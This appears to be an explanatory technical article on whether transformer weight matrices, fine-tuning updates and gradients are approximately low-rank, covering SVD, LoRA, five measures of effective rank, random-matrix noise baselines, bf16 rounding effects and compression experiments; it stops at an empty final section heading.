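# Are the best neural network weights approximately low-rank? The evidence, and what it means for parameter-efficient training

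## What does it mean for a weight matrix to be low-rank?

Low-rank methods reduce the memory or computation needed to train or store a neural network by replacing a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. This loses little if the large matrix is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few directions account for nearly all of its magnitude. Many methods that use less memory or computation to adapt a large language model to a new task assume that some matrix is approximately low-rank. Depending on the method, that matrix may be the trained weights, the change that further training makes to those weights, or the gradient used in a single training step.

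### The matrices in a transformer

Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer. It represents each token of text (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns turns an input vector x of length n into an output vector Wx of length m. The entries of W, called weights, start out random, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text.

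Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens and uses four matrices. The query and key matrices turn each token's vector into a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key scores how much the second token matters to the first. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The layer uses these shares to average the vectors that the value matrix produces, and the output matrix maps the result back to the original width. The MLP handles each token separately. In the usual modern design, its gate and up matrices both expand the vector, and a nonlinear function transforms the gate's result. The layer then multiplies the two results entry by entry, and the down matrix shrinks the product.

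The seven matrices in each layer add up to 168 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and 252 in Qwen3-8B. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured all 168 matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

### Rank and the singular value decomposition

The rank of an m × n matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Counting rows gives the same number, so the rank cannot exceed the smaller of m and n. A matrix that reaches this limit has full rank. A matrix of rank k can produce outputs in only k independent directions, and it sends n − k independent input directions to zero. It can be stored as the product of an m × k matrix and a k × n matrix, which takes k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the factored form is smaller when k is below 2,048.

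The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces. Each piece consists of an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, the singular value: the matrix turns a unit vector along v into a vector of length σ along u. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. Boston University's *SVD*, a set of course notes, works out by hand a matrix with three rows and two columns, whose singular values are √3 and 1. Its two pieces are:

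```
| 1  1 |     | 1.0  1.0 |     |  0.0   0.0 |
| 0  1 |  =  | 0.5  0.5 |  +  | -0.5   0.5 |
| 1  0 |     | 0.5  0.5 |     |  0.5  -0.5 |
```

Each piece on the right has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The matrix on the left has rank 2, the highest possible for its size. Its squared entries sum to 4, and so do its squared singular values, which are 3 and 1. These two sums are equal for every matrix, and their value is the matrix's energy (the square of its Frobenius norm). Here the piece with the larger singular value accounts for three quarters of the energy.

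Dropping the weaker piece leaves a rank-1 matrix whose squared error, summed over all entries, is 1. No other rank-1 matrix comes closer. That is the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, although Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, trace the result back to Schmidt in 1907. For any matrix and any k, keeping the k strongest pieces of the SVD gives the best approximation of rank k, and the squared error equals the sum of the squared singular values left out:

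‖A − A_k‖² = σ²_{k+1} + σ²_{k+2} + …

The theorem therefore turns a vague question, whether some low-rank matrix is close to this one, into a calculation with a definite answer.

"Close" here refers to the entries of the matrix, but a language model's loss depends on its outputs. In the example, the full matrix and its rank-1 approximation both map the input (1, 1) to (2, 1, 1). On the input (1, −1), the full matrix gives (0, −1, 1) and the approximation gives zero. How much the approximation harms the model depends on how often inputs like (1, −1) occur and on what later layers do with the result. The singular values don't measure either, so a direction with little energy can still matter a great deal to the model.

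Exact rank is of little use for trained networks because their singular values are almost never exactly zero. Even a tiny random disturbance is enough to give any matrix full rank. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) wrote in *LoRA*, the paper that made low-rank training popular, that the weight matrices of neural networks typically have full rank. Altaf likewise describes real fine-tuning updates as full-rank in the strict sense. Any serious claim about low rank is therefore about approximate rank, and it needs a stated measure of how much of the matrix lies in the directions with small singular values.

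### Weights, updates and gradients

Discussions of low rank involve three matrices of the same shape. The first is the weight matrix W itself. The second is the update ΔW, the weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the weight matrix before it. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model already pretrained on a large body of general text.) The third is the gradient G, the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to each entry of W at one training step. Balzano and colleagues also include the activations, the outputs of a layer, but these contain no weights, and parameter-efficient training methods mostly do not concern them.

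The rank of one of these matrices is a poor guide to the rank of another. Suppose W is a full-rank matrix of width 4,096 and ΔW has rank 16. Adding ΔW can lower the rank by at most 16, so the fine-tuned matrix has rank at least 4,080. Balzano and colleagues also note that adding a low-rank adapter to full-rank pretrained weights generally gives weights that are not low-rank. Evidence that updates are approximately low-rank is therefore not evidence that the weights are. Hu and colleagues originally proposed low rank as a hypothesis about the update only.

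Low-rank training steps can also add up to a high-rank change, since the SVD shows that rank-1 pieces can sum to a matrix of any rank. Suppose each step changes W by a matrix of rank 16. After 256 steps, the total change ΔW can reach rank 4,096 if every step uses new directions, but it has rank at most 16 if they all use the same 16 directions. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that the approximate rank of ΔW grew during full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2.

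Even within one step, the change to the weights can have a different rank from the gradient. Most language models are trained with an optimizer called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient (*Adam*, 2014). Adam moves each weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second. Dividing entry by entry like this can change a matrix's rank. On the first step, the ratio is close to plus or minus one, so the step is roughly the matrix of the gradient's signs. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 gradient whose entry in row i and column j is i − j + ½ has rank 2, but its matrix of signs has rank 4,096.

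The ranks of the weights and gradients are linked in some special cases, such as deep linear networks, which are chains of weight matrices with no nonlinear functions between them. Balzano and colleagues show that capping the rank of every weight matrix in such a network also caps the rank of the gradients. They add that nonlinear functions break this simple link, and transformers contain many of them.

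### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the pretrained model. It takes far more memory than running the model, because training also stores a gradient and Adam's two averages for each weight. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, that means storing another 16.8 million gradient entries and about 33.6 million averages. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 research article from Thinking Machines, notes that these extra numbers are often stored at higher precision than the weights, and that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerator chips as generating text with the same model. Each new task also produces another full copy of the model.

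Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest fixed. Its leading method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced. LoRA keeps the pretrained matrix W frozen and uses in its place

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and training changes only A and B. The adapter rank r is small, commonly between 8 and 64. The product BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, one for each column of B paired with a row of A, so its rank cannot exceed r. The constant α sets the size of the change. Dividing it by r keeps the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) roughly the same when r changes, as Thinking Machines confirmed.

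Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one. The gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG, where ᵀ marks a matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. If A and B both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. With the usual start, only B changes on the first step, and its gradient includes only the part of G that lies along the r random directions in A. A begins to change once B is no longer zero.

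For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at r = 16, the number of trained parameters is 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 that full fine-tuning would train. Biderman and colleagues use the same example.

| For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, r = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| Adam's running averages | 33,554,432 | 262,144 |
| Highest possible rank of ΔW | 4,096 | 16 |

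The frozen weights must stay in memory, so total memory does not fall to 0.78%. Most of the saving during training comes from not storing Adam's averages for those weights, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the memory these averages take up as one of the main motives for LoRA. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reported that training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With r = 4 and adapters on the query and value matrices only, the stored file for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted models needed about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. LoRA does not slow the finished model down, because one can add (α/r)BA to W once and discard the two thin matrices.

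These savings come from using thin matrices and would be the same if the hypothesis behind LoRA were false. The hypothesis matters for quality, because it determines whether the best change of rank 16 is about as good as the best change of any rank. Other methods apply the low-rank assumption to a different matrix. GaLore, for instance, restricts the gradient instead of the update.

### Why "the best weights" needs care

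Large networks have many weight settings with the same loss, so there is no single optimal weight matrix whose rank we could measure. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes classes of settings that encode the same function, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that the minima of the loss often form high-dimensional sets rather than isolated points.

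Their simplest case is a network of two linear layers, with output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix g, replacing W₁ by gW₁ and W₂ by W₂g⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. Multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes exact rank, but it can change the singular values almost arbitrarily. If both layers are the 2 × 2 identity matrix, each of two directions holds half the energy. If g then multiplies the first coordinate by 100, each layer has more than 99.9% of its energy in one direction and looks almost rank-1, but the network's outputs stay the same. Zhao and colleagues show that standard attention allows the same kind of replacement between the query and key matrices of each head (one of several attention units that run side by side in a layer), and between the value and output matrices. Many current models rotate queries and keys according to a token's position, which limits the possible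 replacements for that pair but not for values and outputs. The spectrum of one such matrix therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent pairs training happened to produce.

Exact rank can also differ between networks that compute the same function. If two neurons in a layer have identical input weights, they always produce the same value, so only the sum of their output weights affects the result, as *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) points out. Suppose the two columns of output weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which form a matrix of rank 2. Changing both columns to (½, ½) reduces the rank to 1 but keeps the sum, and therefore the function, the same.

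The training data may also leave part of a matrix undetermined. If every input to the small matrix in the SVD example were a multiple of (1, 1), the rank-2 matrix and its rank-1 approximation would have identical loss, and which one training found would depend on the starting weights. For linear regression with fewer examples than parameters, Balzano and colleagues show that each step of gradient descent is a combination of the training inputs, so any component of the starting weights perpendicular to all the inputs never changes. The same holds for every row of a single linear layer trained this way. Training from a random full-rank start can therefore end in a full-rank matrix even where a rank-1 matrix would have done equally well, because the excess rank is left over from the initialization.

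The SVD of a trained matrix gives the rank of the solution that training found. To learn what rank a good solution needs, one has to limit the rank, either by truncating the trained matrix's SVD or by training under a rank constraint, and check whether the loss rises.

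## How is approximate rank measured?

There are several ways to combine a matrix's singular values into a single number that measures its approximate rank. The results for the same matrix can differ by a factor of ninety, so a statement such as "this update has an effective rank of 800" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

### Five measures

Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_r be the singular values of a matrix, where r is the smaller of its two dimensions. Each direction's share of the energy is pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σ_r²). Altaf compares five measures:

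| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Threshold count | the number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01 σ₁ |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_r) |
| 90% energy rank | the smallest k for which p₁ + … + p_k ≥ 0.9 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / (p₁² + … + p_r²) |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁, the total energy divided by σ₁² |

None of these measures changes if every entry of the matrix doubles, so we can use them to compare matrices with large entries and matrices with tiny ones. If a matrix has k equal singular values and the rest are zero, four of the measures give k, and the 90% energy rank gives 0.9k rounded up. Those four differ from one another only when the nonzero singular values are unequal, as they are in trained networks.

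The threshold count and the energy rank both depend on a chosen cutoff. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026) calls any choice of energy threshold arbitrary, so it also reports the entropy effective rank and the stable rank. The threshold count is just as sensitive to its cutoff. In one fine-tuning update that Altaf measured, 97% of the singular values exceeded 1% of the largest, but only 79% exceeded 10% of it.

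Roy and Vetterli proposed the entropy measure for signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007). Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of shares is spread, and its exponential converts this into a number of directions. The result always lies between 1 and the exact rank. The paper computes the shares from the singular values, but some later work squares the values first, which gives a lower number under the same name.

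Rudelson and Vershynin (2008) introduced stable rank in *Sampling from large matrices*, where they called it "numerical rank". It never exceeds the exact rank and, unlike the exact rank, changes only slightly when the matrix does.

### Why the measures disagree

Three of the five are members of one family, based on the Rényi entropies, which generalize Shannon's with a parameter α called the order:

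R_α = (p₁^α + p₂^α + … + p_r^α)^(1/(1−α))

At order 0, every nonzero share raised to the power 0 is 1, so R₀ counts the nonzero directions. The threshold count is the same thing with very weak directions left out. Order 2 is the participation ratio. As α grows without limit, the largest share outweighs all the others in the sum, and R_α approaches 1/p₁, the stable rank. The entropy effective rank and the energy rank are close relatives of the family but do not belong to it. (Order 1, taken as a limit, is the version of the entropy measure that uses squared singular values.)

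A higher order α gives more weight to the top directions. If one direction has 100 times the energy of another, the two count equally at order 0, but the stronger counts 100 times as much at order 1 and 10,000 times as much at order 2. R_α therefore never increases as the order rises. Altaf points out that this holds for every matrix, so we learn nothing about a matrix from finding that its stable rank is lower than its participation ratio.

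Different measures of approximate rank can give very different values for the same matrix. Suppose a matrix has 1,000 singular values, the first equal to 10 and the other 999 equal to 1. Its total energy is 100 + 999 = 1,099.

- Threshold count: the cutoff is 1% of 10, or 0.1. All 1,000 singular values pass. With a cutoff of 11% instead of 1%, only one would.
- Entropy effective rank: the singular values sum to 1,009, and the entropy is ln 1,009 − (10/1,009) ln 10 ≈ 6.894. Its exponential is about 986.
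- 90% energy rank: 90% of the energy is 989.1. The first direction supplies 100, and another 890 directions are needed for the rest, which makes 891.
- Participation ratio: 1,099² / (10,000 + 999) ≈ 110.
- Stable rank: 1,099 / 100 ≈ 11.

With squared singular values, the entropy measure would give about 723 instead of 986.

### A low stable rank does not make a matrix compressible

This matrix has a stable rank of 11, but no matrix of rank 11 approximates it well. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best rank-11 approximation keeps the 11 strongest directions. Their energy is 100 + 10 = 110, which is only 10% of the total.

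A high stable rank rules out a good low-rank approximation, but a low stable rank doesn't guarantee that one exists. No direction holds more than p₁ of the energy, so k directions together hold at most k × p₁, which is k divided by the stable rank. A rank-16 approximation of a matrix with a stable rank of 1,000 can therefore keep at most 1.6% of the matrix's energy. The energy rank directly measures whether a few directions hold most of the energy.

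Stable rank is more informative about error measured in the spectral norm, which Rudelson and Vershynin mainly used. The spectral norm is the largest output a matrix can produce from any input of length one. In the example, the full matrix has a spectral norm of 10 and the error of its best rank-1 approximation has a spectral norm of 1, so by this measure the matrix is within 10% of rank 1. But if inputs are spread evenly over all directions, they rarely point exactly along the strongest one. The average squared output is then proportional to the energy, and the rank-1 approximation loses 91% of it. Whether the matrix is approximately low-rank therefore depends on the error measure.

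### The noise baseline

These measures have no obvious baseline, so it is hard to tell whether a stable rank of 200 is low for a matrix of width 1,000. In work published in October 2026, Altaf provides a baseline by computing the same measure on a random matrix of the same shape, which has no structure.

The theory of random matrices predicts what that comparison will give. Suppose an m × n matrix contains independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Nobody can predict a single entry, but for large matrices the histogram of singular values settles into a fixed shape that depends only on the ratio of m to n. This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. The histogram has sharp edges: as Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, explains, the largest singular value is close to √m + √n and the smallest is close to the difference of the two roots. The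 energy is the sum of mn squared entries that average 1, so it is close to mn. Dividing the energy by the square of the largest singular value gives the stable rank of noise:

mn / (√m + √n)²

For a square matrix this is n²/(4n) = n/4. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a stable rank of about 1,024, a quarter of the maximum, although none of its directions stands out. The fraction is higher for elongated matrices. For the 4,864 × 896 matrices in the MLP of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula gives 49.0% of full rank, and Altaf measured 49.2% on the difference between two random initializations of that model.

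The same law gives the other measures too. For a random matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, they compare with the invented spectrum as follows:

| Measure | Invented spectrum | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 1,000 | about 987 |
| Entropy effective rank | 986 | about 805 |
| 90% energy rank | 891 | about 510 |
| Participation ratio | 110 | about 500 |
| Stable rank | 11 | about 250 |

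The invented matrix is less concentrated than pure noise by the first three measures, but far more concentrated by participation ratio and stable rank. Both results are correct because its 999 equal singular values form a flatter tail than noise has, and its first singular value exceeds the rest by more than it would in noise.

Altaf reports each measure as a gap, 1 − (value for the update)/(value for noise), so a gap of 0 means the update looks like noise by that measure. For one supervised fine-tuning update, the gap ranged from 2% by the threshold count to 78% by stable rank. A reader who saw only that 97% of the directions passed the threshold would think the update was diffuse, as Altaf admits to having done at first.

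Beating the baseline proves little, however, because a matrix of independent random numbers is the least structured comparison available, and nearly anything that training produces will differ from it. Altaf found by accident that the difference between two unrelated models can have almost the same stable rank as a real fine-tuning update. For the open model OLMo 2 1B, the weights of the fine-tuned checkpoint and the main release of the base model had a cosine similarity of 0.00, so the checkpoint could not have been fine-tuned from that release. Their difference still had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 33.6% for noise and 8.0% for the real update, measured from the correct parent checkpoint.

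### Rounding can erase an update or add false directions

Most developers release model weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring bf16 values near a weight w are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 apart. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) shows that rounding to the nearest value discards every change smaller than |w|/512 and some changes up to |w|/256. Near 0.02, for example, the gap between neighbours is about 0.00012, so a training step of 0.00002, a normal size in fine-tuning, leaves the weight unchanged.

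If the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, steps too small to change a bf16 weight accumulate there until the bf16 value changes. If it updates the bf16 weights directly, those steps are permanently lost (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, 2026). Altaf's first training runs had no 32-bit copy, and between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, so the rank of the updates was an artefact of the number format. After a switch to 32-bit weights, only about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

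Subtracting two released bf16 checkpoints can miss small weight changes, even if training kept a master copy. The difference is usually zero where the total change was smaller than about half the gap between adjacent bf16 values. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) found that 48% of the entries in the difference were zero for a 1-billion-parameter model. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, 26% to 79% were zero after reinforcement learning (training on rewards) or direct preference optimization (DPO, training on pairs of better and worse answers).

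Where the stored difference is not zero, it contains rounding error from both checkpoints. This error behaves much like a small random matrix, which has full rank. Suppose the true update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16 directions of strength 1, and rounding adds noise whose largest singular value is 0.05. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the number of singular values above 1% of the largest then rises from 16 to roughly 3,000, while stable rank rises only from 16 to about 18.5.

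To detect this, Altaf simulates the rounding errors and uses the largest singular value of the resulting error matrix as a floor. Weyl's inequality limits how far an added matrix can shift each singular value, so if the true update has rank k, every singular value of the stored update after the k-th is at most as large as this floor. A singular value above the floor therefore cannot come from rounding alone.

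For most of the released models that Altaf checked, at least 91% of the directions were above the floor. The share was much lower for the late training stages of OLMo 2 1B. Its DPO update had 91% of full rank by the threshold count, but only 13% of the directions were above the floor. For the reinforcement learning stage, the figures were 92% and 3%. The simulation somewhat exaggerates the error because it treats the rounding of the two checkpoints as independent, when the two errors largely cancel for a weight that barely moves. The updates themselves give more direct evidence of rounding, since 39% of the entries in the DPO update and 52% in the reinforcement learning update were exactly zero. Updates this small may therefore appear "nearly full rank" more because of rounding in the storage format than because of the training.

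### What the singular values leave out

A rank measurement describes only the sizes of a matrix's singular directions, not which directions they are, even when it is compared with noise and free of rounding error. This limitation matters in a dispute about post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained "base" model into an "instruct" model, which follows instructions and answers questions. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found that the entropy effective rank of W hardly differed. It averaged about 85% of full rank, and in one key matrix of Qwen3-14B it was 935 both before and after post-training. They took this as evidence that post-training is superficial and largely preserves the singular directions learned in pretraining.

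The second part of that conclusion does not follow from the measurement. Roy and Vetterli proved that multiplying a matrix by any rotation leaves its effective rank unchanged. Rotating a layer's outputs at random would scramble everything the later layers receive without changing the effective rank.

Altaf tested the first part and confirmed the measurement itself. Post-training changed the effective rank of W by only 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% in Qwen3-8B. Altaf then added random updates to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, each scaled so that every matrix changed by as much energy as in the real post-training. Altaf used GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, to test whether the model still worked.

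| Qwen3-0.6B | Change in effective rank of W | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 59.5% |
| Base + random update (two draws) | 0.50% | 4.1% and 4.8% |
| Base + random directions with the real update's singular values | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| Instruct model (real update) | 0.13% | 64.5% |

An update that changed the effective rank by half a percent destroyed most of the model's ability at arithmetic. A nearly unchanged effective rank therefore cannot show whether an update was superficial, deep or ruinous. This does not mean that post-training is deep, and Altaf does not claim that it is. Across seven pairs of models, random updates changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real ones did. That is a sign of structure in the real updates, but it is visible only in the comparison with noise.

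The random update in the third row of the table has the same singular values as the real one, so all five measures give the two updates identical scores. The updates differ only in the directions attached to those singular values, but the real one produces a working assistant and the random one produces a broken model.

The test covers one model and one task, and some of the lost accuracy came from overlong answers. Between 29% and 59% of the answers from the randomly altered base models hit the length limit. But only 7–8% of the answers that finished were correct, compared with 63% for the intact base model. The instruct model scored 64.5% with its own chat format. With the base model's prompt, the base model plus the real update scored only 19.9%, mostly because the limit cut off its long answers. Of the answers it finished, 42% were correct.

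Wu and colleagues also built an editing method that keeps the update's strongest directions, up to its effective rank, and shrinks the rest. They reported that it raised average scores on all seven models they tested, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On Qwen3-0.6B the cutoff is so high that the edit changes only 1.1% of the update's energy, and Altaf found no measurable effect on GSM8K. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.1 points for this model. Altaf, using a different evaluation setup, found a gain of less than one point, with an uncertainty of about three points either way, so a small gain remains possible. Wu and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-8B also gives reason for caution. Simpler truncations at arbitrary cutoffs changed the average by between −0.25 and +0.49 points, and the top of that range is not far short of the 0.75 points they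 credit to their method.

Measuring how much a direction matters requires removing it and running the model. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests for directions above and below the Marchenko–Pastur edge. In Mistral-7B, deleting every attention direction above the edge cut accuracy on MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark, from 62.7% to 26.9%, which is about chance. That fits the idea that strong directions carry what the model has learned. In LLaMA-3-8B, however, deleting 7,013 below-edge directions from the value matrices, about a fifth of all directions in those matrices, also reduced accuracy to about chance, from 66.0% to 25.4%. Deleting nearly seven times as many below-edge directions from the output matrices lowered accuracy by only about five points.

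Training can also change how much a weak direction matters. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from BERT, an older language model, and then fine-tuned it to answer yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy was about the same as without the removal, but it dropped sharply when they removed the values after fine-tuning instead.

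## Are the weights of pretrained language models low-rank?

Pretrained weight matrices concentrate their energy (the sum of their squared singular values) in fewer directions than random matrices do, but most are far from low-rank because a long tail of weaker directions still holds much of the energy. Query and key matrices are the closest to low-rank, while value matrices and the MLP's up and down matrices are generally further from it. Removing directions with very little energy can also do serious damage, so the singular values alone make weights look more compressible than they are.

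### The spectra of pretrained weights

Altaf compared the pretrained weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, with random matrices of the same shapes. The values below are percentages of the maximum rank, averaged over all attention and MLP matrices.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Noise | SmolLM2-360M | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.6% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 99.6% |
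| Entropy effective rank | 84.6% | 92.8% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| 90% energy rank | 59.0% | 71.6% | 56.2% | 65.9% |
| Participation ratio | 53.7% | 75.4% | 48.8% | 66.8% |
| Stable rank | 17.8% | 43.6% | 14.0% | 35.4% |

The weights have lower rank than noise by all five measures, and the gap is largest for stable rank. On average, the strongest direction of a Qwen2.5-0.5B matrix holds 2.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% in noise. Larger models look much the same. Altaf found an effective rank of 84% of the maximum in Qwen3-0.6B and 86% in Qwen3-8B.

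A 90% energy rank of 59% is too high for factoring to save much storage. Replacing an m × n matrix with two factors saves storage only if their rank is below mn/(m + n), which is half of full rank for a square matrix. If 59% of the directions in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix are needed to hold 90% of its energy, the two factors would take 18% more storage than the original matrix.

That calculation uses an average over matrices of different shapes. Factoring elongated matrices saves storage up to a higher rank, 84% of the maximum for the MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Square matrices tend to have a lower energy rank than the average, since even in a random one, the strongest 51% of directions hold 90% of the energy. In some trained square matrices, considerably fewer directions hold that much. Dewage and colleagues found that in LLaMA-3-8B, the strongest 1,535 of the 4,096 directions in a query matrix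 hold 90% of the energy on average. Two factors of that rank would take 75% of the original storage.

### Which matrices come closest to low rank?

The clearest evidence for low-rank weights comes from Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights*. They plotted the singular values of every matrix in LLaMA-2-7B. Query and key matrices had a few large singular values followed by many small ones, while the MLP up and down projection matrices had much flatter spectra. Matrices in the first and last layers were usually closer to low-rank than those in the middle.

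Altaf's measurements of Qwen2.5-0.5B partly agree. The stable rank of its query matrices is 5.8% of the maximum, compared with 25.2% for noise, and that of its gate matrices is 7.1%, compared with 49.2%. The value matrices are nearly as diffuse as noise, at 45.3% compared with 53.5%. The down matrices have a stable rank of 13.5%, compared with 49.3% for noise. They are more concentrated than the results for LLaMA-2-7B would suggest, although a low stable rank can come from a single strong direction.

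Dewage and colleagues also found that the energy in value matrices is spread across many directions. In LLaMA-2-7B, the strongest 1,392 of 4,096 value directions hold 79% of the energy, compared with about 75% for random noise under the Marchenko–Pastur law. In LLaMA-3-8B, the strongest 1,535 query directions hold 90%, compared with 79% for noise.

Dewage and colleagues classify all these directions as outliers from the random range, but their threshold is too low. For a square matrix, they estimate the noise variance as half the median squared singular value. With the usual formula for the upper edge, this puts the threshold at about a third of its correct value, and about 31% of the directions in a purely random matrix would count as outliers. The 33% to 39% of directions they classify as outliers in square matrices are therefore much weaker evidence of learned structure than they appear.

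Jaiswal and colleagues used the differences between matrices in a compression method called WeLore. It rescales each matrix's singular values to a common scale, then deletes those below a single threshold for the whole model. Matrices with a few dominant singular values therefore lose more directions than those whose singular values are similar in size. At a threshold that removes half of all directions, most query matrices in LLaMA-2-7B keep fewer than 400 of their 4,096 directions.

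Researchers test such a cut by measuring how it changes perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The uncompressed LLaMA-2-7B scored 7.03 on C4, a collection of web text.

| Share of directions removed | Same share from every matrix | WeLore | WeLore, then brief retraining |
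|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.58 | 7.13 | 7.15 |
| 20% | 16.43 | 8.28 | 7.40 |
| 30% | 91.99 | 14.41 | 8.18 |
| 40% | no valid result | 78.17 | 9.47 |
| 50% | no valid result | 1,836.62 | 11.87 |

Removing the weakest 20% of directions from every matrix more than doubled the perplexity. A cut of that size would not save storage, because this model's square attention matrices take less space only when more than 50% of directions are removed, and its MLP matrices only when more than 27% are. The removed directions held little energy. In a random matrix, the weakest 20% hold about 0.7% of the energy if the matrix is square and about 6% if it has the shape of this model's MLP matrices.

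WeLore did far better with the same number of directions removed, so the differences between matrices are real and useful. But at the 50% setting, where query matrices lose over 90% of their directions, the model no longer worked. Training largely repaired this damage, as the last column shows. When Jaiswal and colleagues trained only the factored matrices, on 0.7 million tokens, perplexity fell from 1,836.62 to 11.87. A much better solution of the same rank therefore existed, which truncating the trained weights did not produce. That solution was still clearly worse than the original model, and it kept 67% of the parameters.

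### Do the weakest directions matter?

Staats and colleagues compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Most fell within the range the law predicts for random matrices. Query matrices had large outliers above this range, while attention output matrices had few. Several MLP matrices also had singular values below the range.

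Staats and colleagues tested whether the outliers reflect something learned by comparing them with the model's activations. They ran ordinary text through each model and computed the covariance matrix of the inputs to a layer. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently. For each input direction in the SVD of W, they recorded the largest dot product with any eigenvector, where 1 means the two directions coincide.

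In an up matrix of BERT, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. The inputs have 768 dimensions, so the best match by chance would be a little above 0.1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions with the smallest singular values in the gate and up matrices also aligned with the activations. In the Pythia checkpoints, the strongest directions were already aligned after 1,000 training steps, but the weakest became aligned much later. In *SMoA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap in Llama-2-7B for directions above the random range.

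Staats and colleagues then sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups by size, set one group to zero in all matrices of one type, and measured the rise in perplexity. Removing the largest tenth did the most harm for every type. In the query, key and value matrices, removing groups of smaller values did steadily less harm. But in the up and down matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing a group from the middle.

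The shape of these matrices helps to explain this. A random square matrix has many singular values near zero, so it hardly responds to many input directions even before training. Pythia's MLP matrices are four times as long as they are wide, and the smallest singular value of a random matrix of that shape is about a third of the largest. Training can lower some of these values to make the layer respond less to particular inputs. Setting the lowered values to zero can still change the output a lot, because a direction's effect on the output is its singular value times the strength of the inputs along it.

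Dewage and colleagues found that larger models also depend on weak directions, and that the dependence varies with the task. In LLaMA-1-7B, they deleted the 139,423 attention directions below their threshold, about 27% of the total. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions, but by 6 points on MMLU, which tests factual knowledge. In LLaMA-2-7B, the losses were 2.3 and 10 points. Testing a model only on everyday situations can therefore miss damage to its factual knowledge.

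### Why can cutting rank improve a model?

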